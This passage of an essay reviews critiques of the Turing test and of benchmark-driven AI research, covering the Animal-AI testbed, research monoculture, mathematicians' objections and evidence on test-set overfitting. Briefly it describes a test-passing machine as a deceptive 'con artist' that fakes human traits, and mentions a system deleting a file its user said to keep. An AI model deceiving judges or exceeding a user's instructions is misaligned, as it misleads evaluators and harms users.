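The AI researcher Matthew Crosby, whom Kaas cites, made a more systematic case in 2020. He treats the imitation game as a "weak operationalisation" of thinking, in effect a proxy known to be imperfect. A similar proxy would be whether a painting has hung in a busy gallery, used as a test of its importance. That might work until artists heard about it and got a friendly curator to hang their paintings, or put them up themselves.

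Crosby proposes five qualities that a good marker of thinking should have, and thinks that the imitation game has them only in part.

| Quality | What it requires | How the imitation game does, according to Crosby |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Success should depend on abilities that belong to thinking | Fairly well, unless the judge only exchanges pleasantries |
| Expansive | The test should cover as many aspects of thinking as possible | Well in principle, but only as broadly as the judge's questions |
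| Solvable by exemplars | Most known thinkers should pass, and few other things should | Badly, because the bar is too high |
| Unpredictable | Developers should not be able to prepare the answers | Well with inventive judges, badly with predictable ones |
| Leading to actionable research | The test should give researchers something they can work on | It inspired progress in AI but had not led to thinking machines |

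Three of these scores depend heavily on who asks the questions, so a better interrogator would raise them without any change to the test. The exemplar criterion is more damaging, because crows, dogs and babies can't play the game at all, and if any of them think, the test misses them. Crosby's claim that a standard of average human performance excludes roughly half of all people is unconvincing, since a person whom a judge mistakes for a machine hasn't shown any lack of intelligence.

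Crosby's deeper objection is to starting with language. In every creature known to think, the abilities to perceive, predict and act came first, and language, where there is any, developed from them. Turing's test leaves out these earlier abilities. Crosby believes this encouraged researchers to work from the top down, modelling reasoning and language separately from the senses, and argues that they should now work from the bottom up.

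### Tests borrowed from animals

Crosby's alternative draws on experiments with animals and young children. In one, named after Aesop's fable of the thirsty crow, food floats out of reach in a container of water, and the animal has to drop in stones to raise the level. Some members of the crow family can do this, but it is unclear how much reasoning they need, because an animal could drop a stone by accident, see the food come closer and repeat the action.

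The Animal-AI testbed, which Crosby and colleagues built, moves such experiments into a simulated three-dimensional arena with simple physics. The AI system receives its speed and a view of the arena from its own position, as a grid of pixels. It can move forwards or backwards and turn, and it has to collect as much food as possible before time runs out. The testbed's 900 variations range from food in plain sight to problems that need several steps.

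In a test of delayed gratification, a piece of green food lies within reach while rails above it slowly release yellow food. Taking the green food at once ends the test, so the system has to wait. In a test of number, food moves out of sight behind barriers, and the system has to choose the side where three pieces went instead of the side with one visible piece and one hidden piece. In a test of tool use, it has to push a box into a gap to make a bridge. Developers know the arena and the kinds of test in advance, but not the exact arrangements.

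More than 60 teams entered a competition on these tests in 2019. The best systems solved about 40 per cent of them, while Crosby, playing as a human, solved them all. Crosby also wrote a simple program that mostly headed for green and yellow objects and avoided red ones, and it scored 34 per cent. The leading entries therefore scored only about six points higher than a program with no memory or planning. They did worst on tests that required those abilities, with a top score of 33 per cent on tests involving a detour and 26 per cent on tests that involved keeping track of where the food could be.

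Hiding the arrangements worked well against shortcuts, but secrecy would do the same for a test of language. Crosby admits that developers who knew about the box-bridge problem could fairly easily train a system on it, and that publishing the tests after the competition made them vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Crosby planned a new hidden set in response, and Hernández-Orallo, who helped organise the competition, has since announced a third version of the environment.

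So the case for animal tests rests on relevance and exemplars. Both depend on the idea that thinking grows out of acting in a physical environment. Crosby takes this as a premise, citing work on embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on the body's interactions with the world. This is a reasonable description of how animals came to think, but it doesn't follow that machines must develop thought the same way. How far current models can solve such tasks is an empirical question.

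### Human likeness as a goal for engineers

Hayes and Ford think the test would be a bad goal even if its results were perfectly valid. They conclude that a winning machine would be "an artificial con artist", because it would have to hide any inhuman talents, watch the impression it was making and persuade the judge that its human opponent was the machine.

Hayes and Ford also criticise the test as an experiment. It counts as a success when the judge detects no difference, and psychology students learn not to design experiments that way, because someone might always have found a difference by looking harder. They add that the test cannot measure partial progress, since a player who gave himself away in 10 per cent of what he said would almost always lose.

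This last point depends on the length of the game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If each answer independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving the man away, he gets through five questions 59 per cent of the time and 20 questions 12 per cent of the time. Judges could also state their confidence instead of giving a bare verdict. Many games would then produce a graded score, which would remove much of the difficulty.

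The argument that imitating humans is of little use is harder to dismiss. Hayes and Ford point out that there are already plenty of humans, and that computers are often valuable because they are unlike us. They compare the Turing test to the early days of aviation, when inventors copied feathers, beaks and flapping wings. In their account, progress came quickly once people stopped imitating birds. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, uses the same comparison and adds that the Wright brothers succeeded by studying aerodynamics carefully. We still don't know how to build a practical aircraft with flapping wings, but aviation hasn't needed one. Whitby wanted a theory of intelligence as independent of humans as aerodynamics is of birds.

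The comparison with flight was more convincing in the 1990s than it is now. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and this has led to useful machines, even though nobody has produced the general theory that Whitby wanted. But the models don't copy the workings of the brain in any detail, so a defender of the comparison could say that they reproduce a human ability without copying its mechanism, much as aircraft fly without copying birds. That would preserve the point about mechanisms, but Hayes and Ford also objected to human-like performance as a goal.

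The critics also disagree about which path would have been right. Hayes and Ford were happy with specialised systems, which they called "useful idiot savants". They complained that people dismissed expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field) as brittle because the Turing test had led people to expect an all-round human mind. Hernández-Orallo's worry about "specialization drift" is the opposite, that AI systems have become too narrow.

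If Hayes and Ford are right that the Turing test pushed AI towards breadth, it can hardly have caused a drift towards chess programs. Hernández-Orallo's complaint fits benchmarks much better than it fits a test in which the interrogator can change the subject at any time.

### How many researchers aimed at the test?

Goodhart's law applies only when people optimise for a measure. Most of the evidence suggests that few AI researchers ever seriously tried to pass the Turing test, and much of that evidence comes from the test's critics. Hayes and Ford write that anyone who announced passing the test as an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously. Whitby concedes that few researchers, if any, would openly agree that working to pass it is real AI research. By Whitby's chronology, the test distracted AI researchers from better work only between 1966 and 1973, and after that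 it distracted mainly philosophers.

In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, Moor (2001) found no serious AI competitors on the horizon. Crosby and Kaas illustrate the field's progress with projects such as image recognition, Atari games, chess and Go, none of which involve conversation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that hardly any serious thinker saw the test as defining the field looks slightly too strong. Hayes and Ford quote Matthew Ginsberg's 1993 textbook, which defines AI as the attempt to build a system "that can reliably pass the Turing Test", and they say that some long-standing research programmes still took guidance from the test. However, a textbook definition is weak evidence of what researchers worked on day to day.

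Whitby falls back on the claim that Turing's paper influenced the field at a "subconscious or subcultural level". This may be true, but an influence that researchers would deny, and that doesn't appear in their stated goals, is very hard to distinguish from no influence. Establishing it would require evidence that people passed over promising work because it didn't seem human enough. Whitby offers little evidence of this, and Hayes and Ford's example concerns the reputation of expert systems, which by their own account were hugely successful as a technology.

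The charge of top-down research also fits the hand-written symbolic programs of later decades much better than it fits Turing's 1950 paper. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out that Turing expected the machines that passed to learn from experience and develop somewhat like children. Crosby likewise credits him with foreseeing machines that learn from reward and punishment.

Later events have undercut some of the critics' predictions. Whitby thought that a machine would probably never pass, and doubted that enough memory and performance alone could produce success. Crosby wrote in 2020 that 70 years of top-down work had failed to produce thinking machines. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a general-purpose language model, passed a Turing test, which "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

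Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have really passed the Turing test and whether passing would show intelligence. However, the case for their intelligence no longer depends on the test. In an essay that Johnson describes for the University of California, Chen and colleagues argue that current models have general intelligence if individual humans do. They look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for strong performance in each. An interrogator can examine most of this by text, so their argument favours Moor, but it does much less to answer Crosby, whose tasks involve navigating a physical space.

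Language models don't fit neatly into Crosby's scheme either. They learn from examples, as in a bottom-up approach, but they started from text instead of the senses. Their success shows that starting from text can achieve a lot, which Crosby's account gave little reason to expect, but it doesn't show that the neglected approach of starting from the senses would have failed.

### Looking behind the behaviour

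Some critics blame behavioural tests in general. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that companies now advertise high scores in the spirit of the Turing test, and that there are hard limits to what observing behaviour can reveal about intelligence. Millière wants researchers to stop pursuing high scores and study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

Kaas uses two chess programs to show why mechanisms matter. Both AlphaZero and the older Deep Blue would seem intelligent to judges who saw only their moves. But Deep Blue relied on enormous searches and rules supplied by human experts, while AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games. Kaas thinks that someone who learnt this might reasonably stop calling Deep Blue intelligent. Both Kaas and Moor hold that knowing how a system works can overturn a judgement based on its behaviour, though neither thinks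 we need that knowledge before making one.

In the extreme case, a machine might pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by McDermott that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Memorisation alone therefore can't explain a long and varied conversation, but memorisation combined with limited reasoning could explain much of one. It is hard to tell from a system's answers alone how much it is using each.

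Evaluators could also take a middle course between counting correct answers and examining a system's internal workings. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports on a 2025 conference in Cambridge about what should come after the Turing test. Participants suggested recording how long systems take, what kinds of mistakes they make and how accuracy changes with speed. Such patterns might show whether a system reasoned its way to an answer, retrieved it or guessed. They are still outputs, though, so a developer who knew evaluators wanted human-like delays could add them, much as the Loebner winner added typing errors.

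Hernández-Orallo (2020) observes in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that AI research had moved further away from the test while reviving two of its main ingredients, imitation and an adversary. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one program produces imitations and another tries to tell them from the real thing, much like Turing's game with a machine as the judge. This resemblance doesn't establish that the engineers got the idea from Turing or that using it made AI any narrower.

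### Diversity, partnership and systemicity

In August 2026 Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors published "The next Turing tests" in *Science*. According to a summary in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), the article accepts that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but argues that its emphasis on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. This argument is more plausible than the claim that researchers were trying to pass the test.

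However, Turing may not be the main reason for that emphasis. Forward, in *Imitation and Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Henry Shevlin's view that designing AI to be human-like is a commercial goal, not a scientific one. Adding a chat interface to a language model turned it into ChatGPT, a product that sold around the world. If Shevlin is right, companies would have had good reason to make AI seem human even if Turing had never written his paper.

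The *Science* article proposes to judge AI from three standpoints instead. One of these, diversity, is whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role, so systems don't all have to be ranked on a single scale that runs up to humans and beyond. This directly addresses Hayes and Ford's complaint, since a system could be excellent for its purpose and quite unlike a person.

Partnership concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent on it and without skills they used to have. Systemicity concerns the effects on society, including people who never use the system. These two standpoints replace intelligence as the goal, as well as changing the measure, because a very intelligent machine could do badly on both and a limited one could do well.

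These standpoints would also be much harder to measure than conversation. It might take years to find out whether a tool has weakened its users' skills, while a benchmark can produce a score in an afternoon. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that if evaluators simply added these standpoints to the existing leaderboards, developers would keep working on the scores that arrive quickly, unless somebody also reduced the rewards for those scores.

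## The case that benchmark competition closes off lines of research

Some critics object to ranking research by score at all, so a better test than Turing's would not satisfy them. They think that any score used to decide which work gets published and funded will drive out approaches that don't raise it, including some that would have become important later.

### From loose evaluation to shared tasks

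In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use archives and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives to trace the habit of ranking by score to the 1980s. They argue that before then, AI had many ideas but no agreed way to choose between them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to reproduce human problem-solving, John McCarthy favoured formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt built neural networks, which loosely imitate the brain. Researchers tested their theories on small "toy problems", but success on these rarely carried over to larger ones.

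Their main funder was the US defence research agency DARPA, which gave large grants to a few elite groups and asked for little in return. According to a history that DARPA itself commissioned, its managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged presentations partly by how nervous the speaker looked. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems collapsed and the money dried up. (Koch and Peterson have a much lower opinion of expert systems than Hayes and Ford did.)

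In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a way to see what the agency was getting for its money. Research groups would compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the group whose program got the most words right would win the grant. All the groups would have to share their methods. This became known as the Common Task Framework, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to make it the norm in AI.

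The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model decisively beat the rule-based system. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who preferred theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

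One of the first effects of benchmark competition was to revive a neglected approach. Two contests settled an argument that years of debate had left unresolved, even though the measure was crude and did not weight words by importance. Similar contests soon spread to information retrieval and computer vision. Over time, a record score became more or less necessary for publication at the main machine-learning conferences, though not always sufficient.

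### The concentration on deep learning

For about 25 years, machine learning researchers competed on scores without settling on a single method. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at some point. Koch and Peterson think this was partly because data and computing power were scarce, so no method could greatly outperform the others. Researchers also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Their papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from little data. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final scores.

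In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals. Its design was nearly identical to a network from 1989, but its developers trained it on graphics processors, chips originally made for video games and film effects. This allowed them to increase the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from about 10,000 to 60 million. Other kinds of model could not make as much use of these chips or of larger datasets. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the alternatives stagnated.

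Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces diversity. They argue that competition for record scores encourages caution, but that this only partly explains the monoculture. Bigger networks also needed data and computers that a few large technology companies owned, and those companies preferred predictable returns. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

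The abstract of a later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Large networks are so opaque that other scientists struggle to judge them by anything except their scores, and large networks are also the best way to get high scores.

According to Koch and Peterson, the field gave up methods that were easier to explain, needed less data and electricity, and had more theory behind them. But they think nobody can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge, and that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because the field let outsiders set its agenda. Passing the Turing test, they write, required "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind".

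### Why unfashionable ideas need to survive

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a monoculture will be harmful in the long run. It borrows the term exaptation from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. For example, some bones in the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw.

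Ideas, like graphics processors, can prove useful for purposes they weren't developed for. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. Nobody at the time could have designed a benchmark that gave the thesis credit for its later use. Such an idea has to survive until somebody finds the use, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that competition by score makes this less likely through three mechanisms.

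Benchmark competition affects who can take part in research. Record scores require computing power and engineering support, which favours large, well-funded teams over small ones and over people from other disciplines. NeurIPS, now one of the main machine-learning conferences, began as a coalition of neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, physicists and computer scientists, but most of these groups have since become marginal there. Lotfi and colleagues think this matters because major advances often come from unusual combinations of fields. Attention, a central mechanism in today's language models, came from work on translation, which combined machine learning with linguistics. AlphaFold2 later adapted models of this kind to predict the shapes of proteins. The researchers write that solving a great problem in biology "required having had linguists in AI".

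Attention is an awkward example for them because it came partly from language research, a heavily benchmarked field and one of the first where DARPA-style contests took hold. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks can sustain specialised communities, but say that exchange between fields needs a more varied environment. The history of attention supports their view that variety is valuable, but it doesn't show that benchmarks reduced it.

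Benchmarks also influence what people work on. Someone with a new approach has to match the scores of established methods, which have had years of tuning and come with shared code and suitable hardware. Someone who improves an established method starts with these advantages. Ben Recht, whom Lotfi and colleagues quote, compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that only pursues goals where gradual improvement is possible. Bad luck can add to the newcomer's disadvantage. *Position* cites findings that the choice of test set often decides which model looks better, and that random differences between training runs can swamp the reported gains.

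Finally, evaluators can reward only what they know how to specify. Early computer vision benchmarks were built around particular sensors, object categories and controlled conditions that later proved a poor match for robotics. Early choices are also hard to reverse, because each success brings an approach more tools and users. But this problem isn't unique to benchmarks. Expert reviewers can't foresee future uses either, and the linguists who dismissed hidden Markov models didn't need a leaderboard to do so. The handicap for newcomers is the mechanism most specific to competition by score.

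### Three historical cases

The main example is from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers moved from neural networks to support vector machines, which separate categories by looking for the widest possible gap between them. Support vector machines seemed stronger on the benchmarks of the time. Lotfi and colleagues call this shift "locally rational but ultimately misleading", since neural networks later became the foundation of the field.

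Koch and Peterson's history suggests that benchmarks deserve less of the blame. In their account, neural networks fell out of favour largely because they were difficult to train. Backpropagation did not guarantee the best solution, so researchers had to adjust and retrain networks repeatedly. Ordinary processors were slow, and custom chips were too expensive. Support vector machines also had mathematical guarantees that appealed to theorists. The benchmarks seem to have shown correctly which method worked better with the data and computers of the day, but they were a poor guide to which would work better with far more of both.

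Neural networks had also been neglected for a long time before benchmarks became dominant. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple networks could not solve a certain class of problems. Interest did not revive until the 1980s. Koch and Peterson think personal rivalry played a part, because Minsky resented the publicity Rosenblatt was getting.

Researchers published an early neural approach to machine translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation eventually proved itself on benchmarks, and that it first needed more data, faster computers and better training methods. But they object that a new approach may get little support unless it can compete with the old one almost immediately.

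Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to imitate data and another to detect the imitations, are weaker evidence. The 2014 paper that introduced them did not claim that their output was better than that of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The reviewer's doubts show how hard it is to judge an idea before it produces good results. But the paper was accepted without a record score, so it is better evidence that the idea was nearly rejected than that it was delayed.

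### How much did the delay cost?

One objection is that benchmarks eventually vindicated neural networks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks but calls their success in driving progress an "undeniable fact". In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Wilson recalls that the stigma around deep learning began to fade only when deep learning achieved striking results on a benchmark the whole community understood.

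Lotfi and colleagues answer that benchmark competition has "harvested more than it has planted". A few researchers kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had moved on. If they had given up, AlexNet's developers would have had much less to build on. Neglect may also slow the development of ideas that survive.

The length of the delay depends on what was holding the idea back. Suppose neural networks trail by 20 points, and faster computers close the gap by one point a year whatever researchers do. If a few enthusiasts close it by another quarter of a point a year, the networks catch up after 16 years. If a larger group closed it by another full point a year, the networks would catch up after ten, so neglect delays them by six years. But if faster computers close the gap by two points a year, the networks catch up after about nine years with the enthusiasts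 and about seven with the larger group, so neglect delays them by only about two years.

The delay seems to have been fairly short once the hardware and data were available. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, the ImageNet dataset followed in 2009, and AlexNet won in 2012. However, a larger research community might have used graphics processors or built a large dataset sooner, so the delay may have been longer than these dates suggest.

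### What would count against the argument?

All these ideas eventually succeeded. If competition permanently ended work on other ideas, nobody can identify them, which makes the argument hard to test. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the situation to conservation biology. Nobody knows which extinct species would have proved essential, but most people still accept the case for protecting biodiversity.

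The comparison with extinction is imperfect, because researchers can return to a published idea years later. Hidden Markov models succeeded in speech recognition about 20 years after they were published, and the paper that popularised backpropagation for neural networks appeared 16 years after the thesis on rounding errors. Practical know-how is easier to lose, since it disappears when the last people who have it retire or change fields.

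Some evidence could still count against the argument. Different areas of AI adopted shared tasks at different times, so historians could compare how long unfashionable approaches survived before and after each change. If those approaches disappeared just as quickly where there was no leaderboard, benchmarks would probably not be the cause. The argument would also be weaker if neglected ideas, once they became practical, generally won acceptance sooner in areas with benchmarks. The speech contests and AlexNet both fit this pattern, but two famous successes are not a fair sample, and neither are Lotfi and colleagues' own cases.

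Lotfi and colleagues rely instead on signs that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing. They admit that computing costs, industry influence and agreement on methods that work all contribute to this, and claim only that benchmarks plausibly make it worse.

### Alignment and safety

Lotfi and colleagues worry more about the future than the past. They accept that benchmarks have guided research on capabilities well, because capability tasks usually have a right answer that doesn't depend on the evaluator, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. But they think people have to work out together what would count as success before asking whether a system is safe, interpretable (open to human understanding) or aligned (in accord with human values). There are several conflicting definitions of alignment, for example, and some criteria of fairness are incompatible under reasonable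 assumptions.

Developers already score models on how often they refuse requests and how biased their answers are. Lotfi and colleagues call these measures progress, but argue that nobody has shown that higher scores correspond to safer or better-aligned systems. They fear that researchers will settle on these measures too soon and neglect the exploratory work that could produce better ones.

This is a problem of construct validity, not of Goodhart's law, but competition could make it worse by committing the field to whichever measure becomes popular first. The contrast between safety and capabilities is also less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. People disagree about what intelligence is too, and some questions about safety have definite answers, such as whether a system deleted a file its user told it to keep. Their argument is most convincing for questions that no test can settle,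 such as whose values a system should follow.

### Proposed remedies

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but make them one standard among several. A conference could rank submissions separately by novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best papers from each list. It could choose partly at random between papers of similar quality, because hurried reviewers tend to rely on the same easily checked signals and so make the same mistakes. It could also treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign that a paper may challenge accepted ideas.

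They also propose long-term funding and protected venues, where exploratory work would have to meet other standards, such as rigour or originality. The history of deep learning partly supports this. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), the established conferences NeurIPS and ICML published much of the work that made the deep learning revolution possible. But deep learning's own conference, ICLR, began in 2013, the year after AlexNet, so it could not have protected the field during its unpopular years.

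A protected venue might also shelter bad research. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably tell a neglected breakthrough from a paper that people rightly ignore. They would therefore protect work for a limited time and check afterwards what came of it. They also consider the objection that rich companies already pay for long-term exploration. They reply that those companies would then choose the questions, and might neglect research on safety because its benefits go to everyone. Other critics might say that safety needs more measurement. Lotfi and colleagues agree that it needs good metrics, but don't want metrics to decide which research survives before anyone has checked them against the real goals.

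They end with an argument from caution. If they are wrong, their proposals would cause "some inefficiency", but if they are right, the field may be discarding what it most needs. This probably understates the harm their proposals could do if they are wrong. DARPA funded AI research for more than two decades without a good way to evaluate it, and Koch and Peterson think this contributed to the collapse that followed. Time limits and later checks would reduce that risk, so they matter more to the proposals than they might seem.

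### When every answer is correct

Mathematicians have made a related complaint about a target that AI systems can hit with correct answers. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, object that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. All 25 original signatories have won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize. They published their declaration three days after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the subject's most famous problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

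The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because mathematicians had to find new methods. Others then discussed and simplified the proof, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies, which often rush to announce solutions, will produce them faster than mathematicians can discuss and simplify the proofs.

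This looks like causal Goodhart. Mathematicians solved hard problems by coming to understand them, so producing the solutions in another way may not bring the same understanding. The solutions can still accurately measure how well an AI system proves theorems, but they have become a worse sign of how much mathematicians understand.

One signatory, Stanislav Smirnov, told 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), that the ideas people come across while exploring a conjecture may matter more than a long proof of it. He compared AI to an excavator at an archaeological site, which digs faster than people do but may destroy what they would have found.

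Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of such a find. At about age 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later made related topics much easier to understand. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter because mathematicians disagree about whether the goal is understanding or solving problems. Some want understanding in order to solve problems, so for them solving a famous problem is much more than a proxy for understanding.

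Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two other criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. If so, output was already a target before AI companies took an interest, and AI has made that output much easier to produce.

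Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. Correct answers are less useful to someone who doesn't know which questions to ask. This is a good reason to want understanding, but it doesn't establish that AI will reduce it. The declaration's warning that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground" is a prediction, and AI might also help people understand the proofs it finds.

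The declaration has at least led to talks about how mathematicians and AI companies should deal with each other. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) describes a nine-member advisory group that grew out of OpenAI's response. Its members are unpaid and aim to represent the interests of mathematicians.

Gowers's research shows that a line of work can lose much of its purpose even when no benchmark is at fault. Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for the project, although Gowers still thinks it is worth understanding how people find proofs. If the group changed direction, someone counting abandoned topics could not tell its project from a promising approach that researchers dropped because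 of low benchmark scores.

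## The case that benchmarks and language have been good guides

Neural networks regained researchers' favour by winning the ImageNet benchmark, and defenders of benchmarks think this was typical. In their view, researchers usually learned which methods were better by competing on a shared test, even though they broke the statistical rules for using test data. A separate argument is that fluent text was a good target, because a system has to learn a great deal besides grammar to predict text well. Either claim could be true without the other, since ImageNet consists of photographs and doesn't test fluency.

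### Hardt's argument

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, but in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems he is puzzled that they worked anyway. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

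Hardt argues that a benchmark both scores models and ranks them, and that only the ranking carries over to other data. A model that gets 83 per cent on one set of photographs may get 72 on a similar set, but if it scores higher than other models on the first set, it will usually do so on the second. Researchers need only the ranking to decide which method to build on. If Hardt is right, Goodhart's law can hold for scores without much harm to research.

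### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether years of competition had spoiled ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as benchmarks. They built a new test set for each, using the same image sources and labelling instructions as the original. The new sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, which no developer could have tuned a model to fit. They then tested a decade's worth of models on these images.

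Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, equivalent to about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The cause could be overfitting to the old images, harder new images, or chance, but with 10,000 images chance accounts for only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Developers had tuned the newer models through more rounds of trial and error on the original test, so if overfitting were the cause, the newer models' scores should have fallen further.

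Models that scored higher on the old test images lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models' ranking also hardly changed. On ImageNet, AlexNet came 64th on both versions, and the model that had ranked first came third.

Harder images seem to explain most of the fall. People who check labels don't always agree that a photograph shows what its label says, so Recht and colleagues built three test sets with different levels of agreement from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test when agreement was highest, but 12 points lower when agreement matched the original test's. This 14-point difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the usual neural networks for images) they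 tested from the years after AlexNet. A score therefore means little without knowing how the images were chosen.

The figures of 1.1 and 1.7 make the newer models look more robust than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while an older method's rose from 14.4 to 26.9. The best model lost fewer percentage points, but its error rate nearly tripled. Recht and colleagues got a better fit with a scale that allows for the ceiling at 100 per cent, and on that scale the two models lost almost the same amount. The results are still evidence against overfitting that grows over time, which is the kind that would change how models rank. Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that had inflated every model's score equally.

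*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a limit to the test's usefulness by comparing models' scores on the original labels with their scores on a corrected set. Among the weaker half of the models, the two scores rose together almost linearly, but they tracked each other less closely among the strongest models. Several models already matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did, so further gains on the original test could partly have come from reproducing its labelling errors.

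### The Kaggle competitions

Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle provide a good test for overfitting. Contestants submit answers for a whole test set but see their score on only one part, so they can adjust their models to that public part. Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part at the end and uses them to decide the winner. It normally splits the test set at random, so neither part should be harder, and a consistent gap between the two scores suggests overfitting.

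*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 scored by plain accuracy, most of the average gaps were within two points of zero and were as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four of these had very little test data (in one case from only seven people) and the fifth had a non-random split. There were more signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, where it would mislead people most, but it was typically less than one point. Contestants apparently found it easier to improve their models than to game the public score.

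This supports Hardt's view that reusing a test does little harm, but not directly his view that it is the rankings that hold up. Roelofs and colleagues found that scores on Kaggle held up well, but they chose not to study rankings because many submissions score so closely that chance alone can reorder them.

### Why reuse did so little damage

In theory, reusing a test could have made its scores meaningless. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and somebody submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores about half, some slightly more and some slightly less. If the person reverses the answers on every sheet that scored below half, and then gives the majority answer to each question, the combined sheet will score about 60 per cent. With 35,000 sheets it will score about 93 per cent, but still only about 50 per cent on new questions.

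The trick depends on tiny differences between useless entries, but researchers mostly ignore entries that don't beat the record. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm called the Ladder, which changes the leaderboard only when a new entry is clearly better than the best so far. A test set can stay reliable through a great many entries under that rule, and they suggested that the field had been following it without meaning to.

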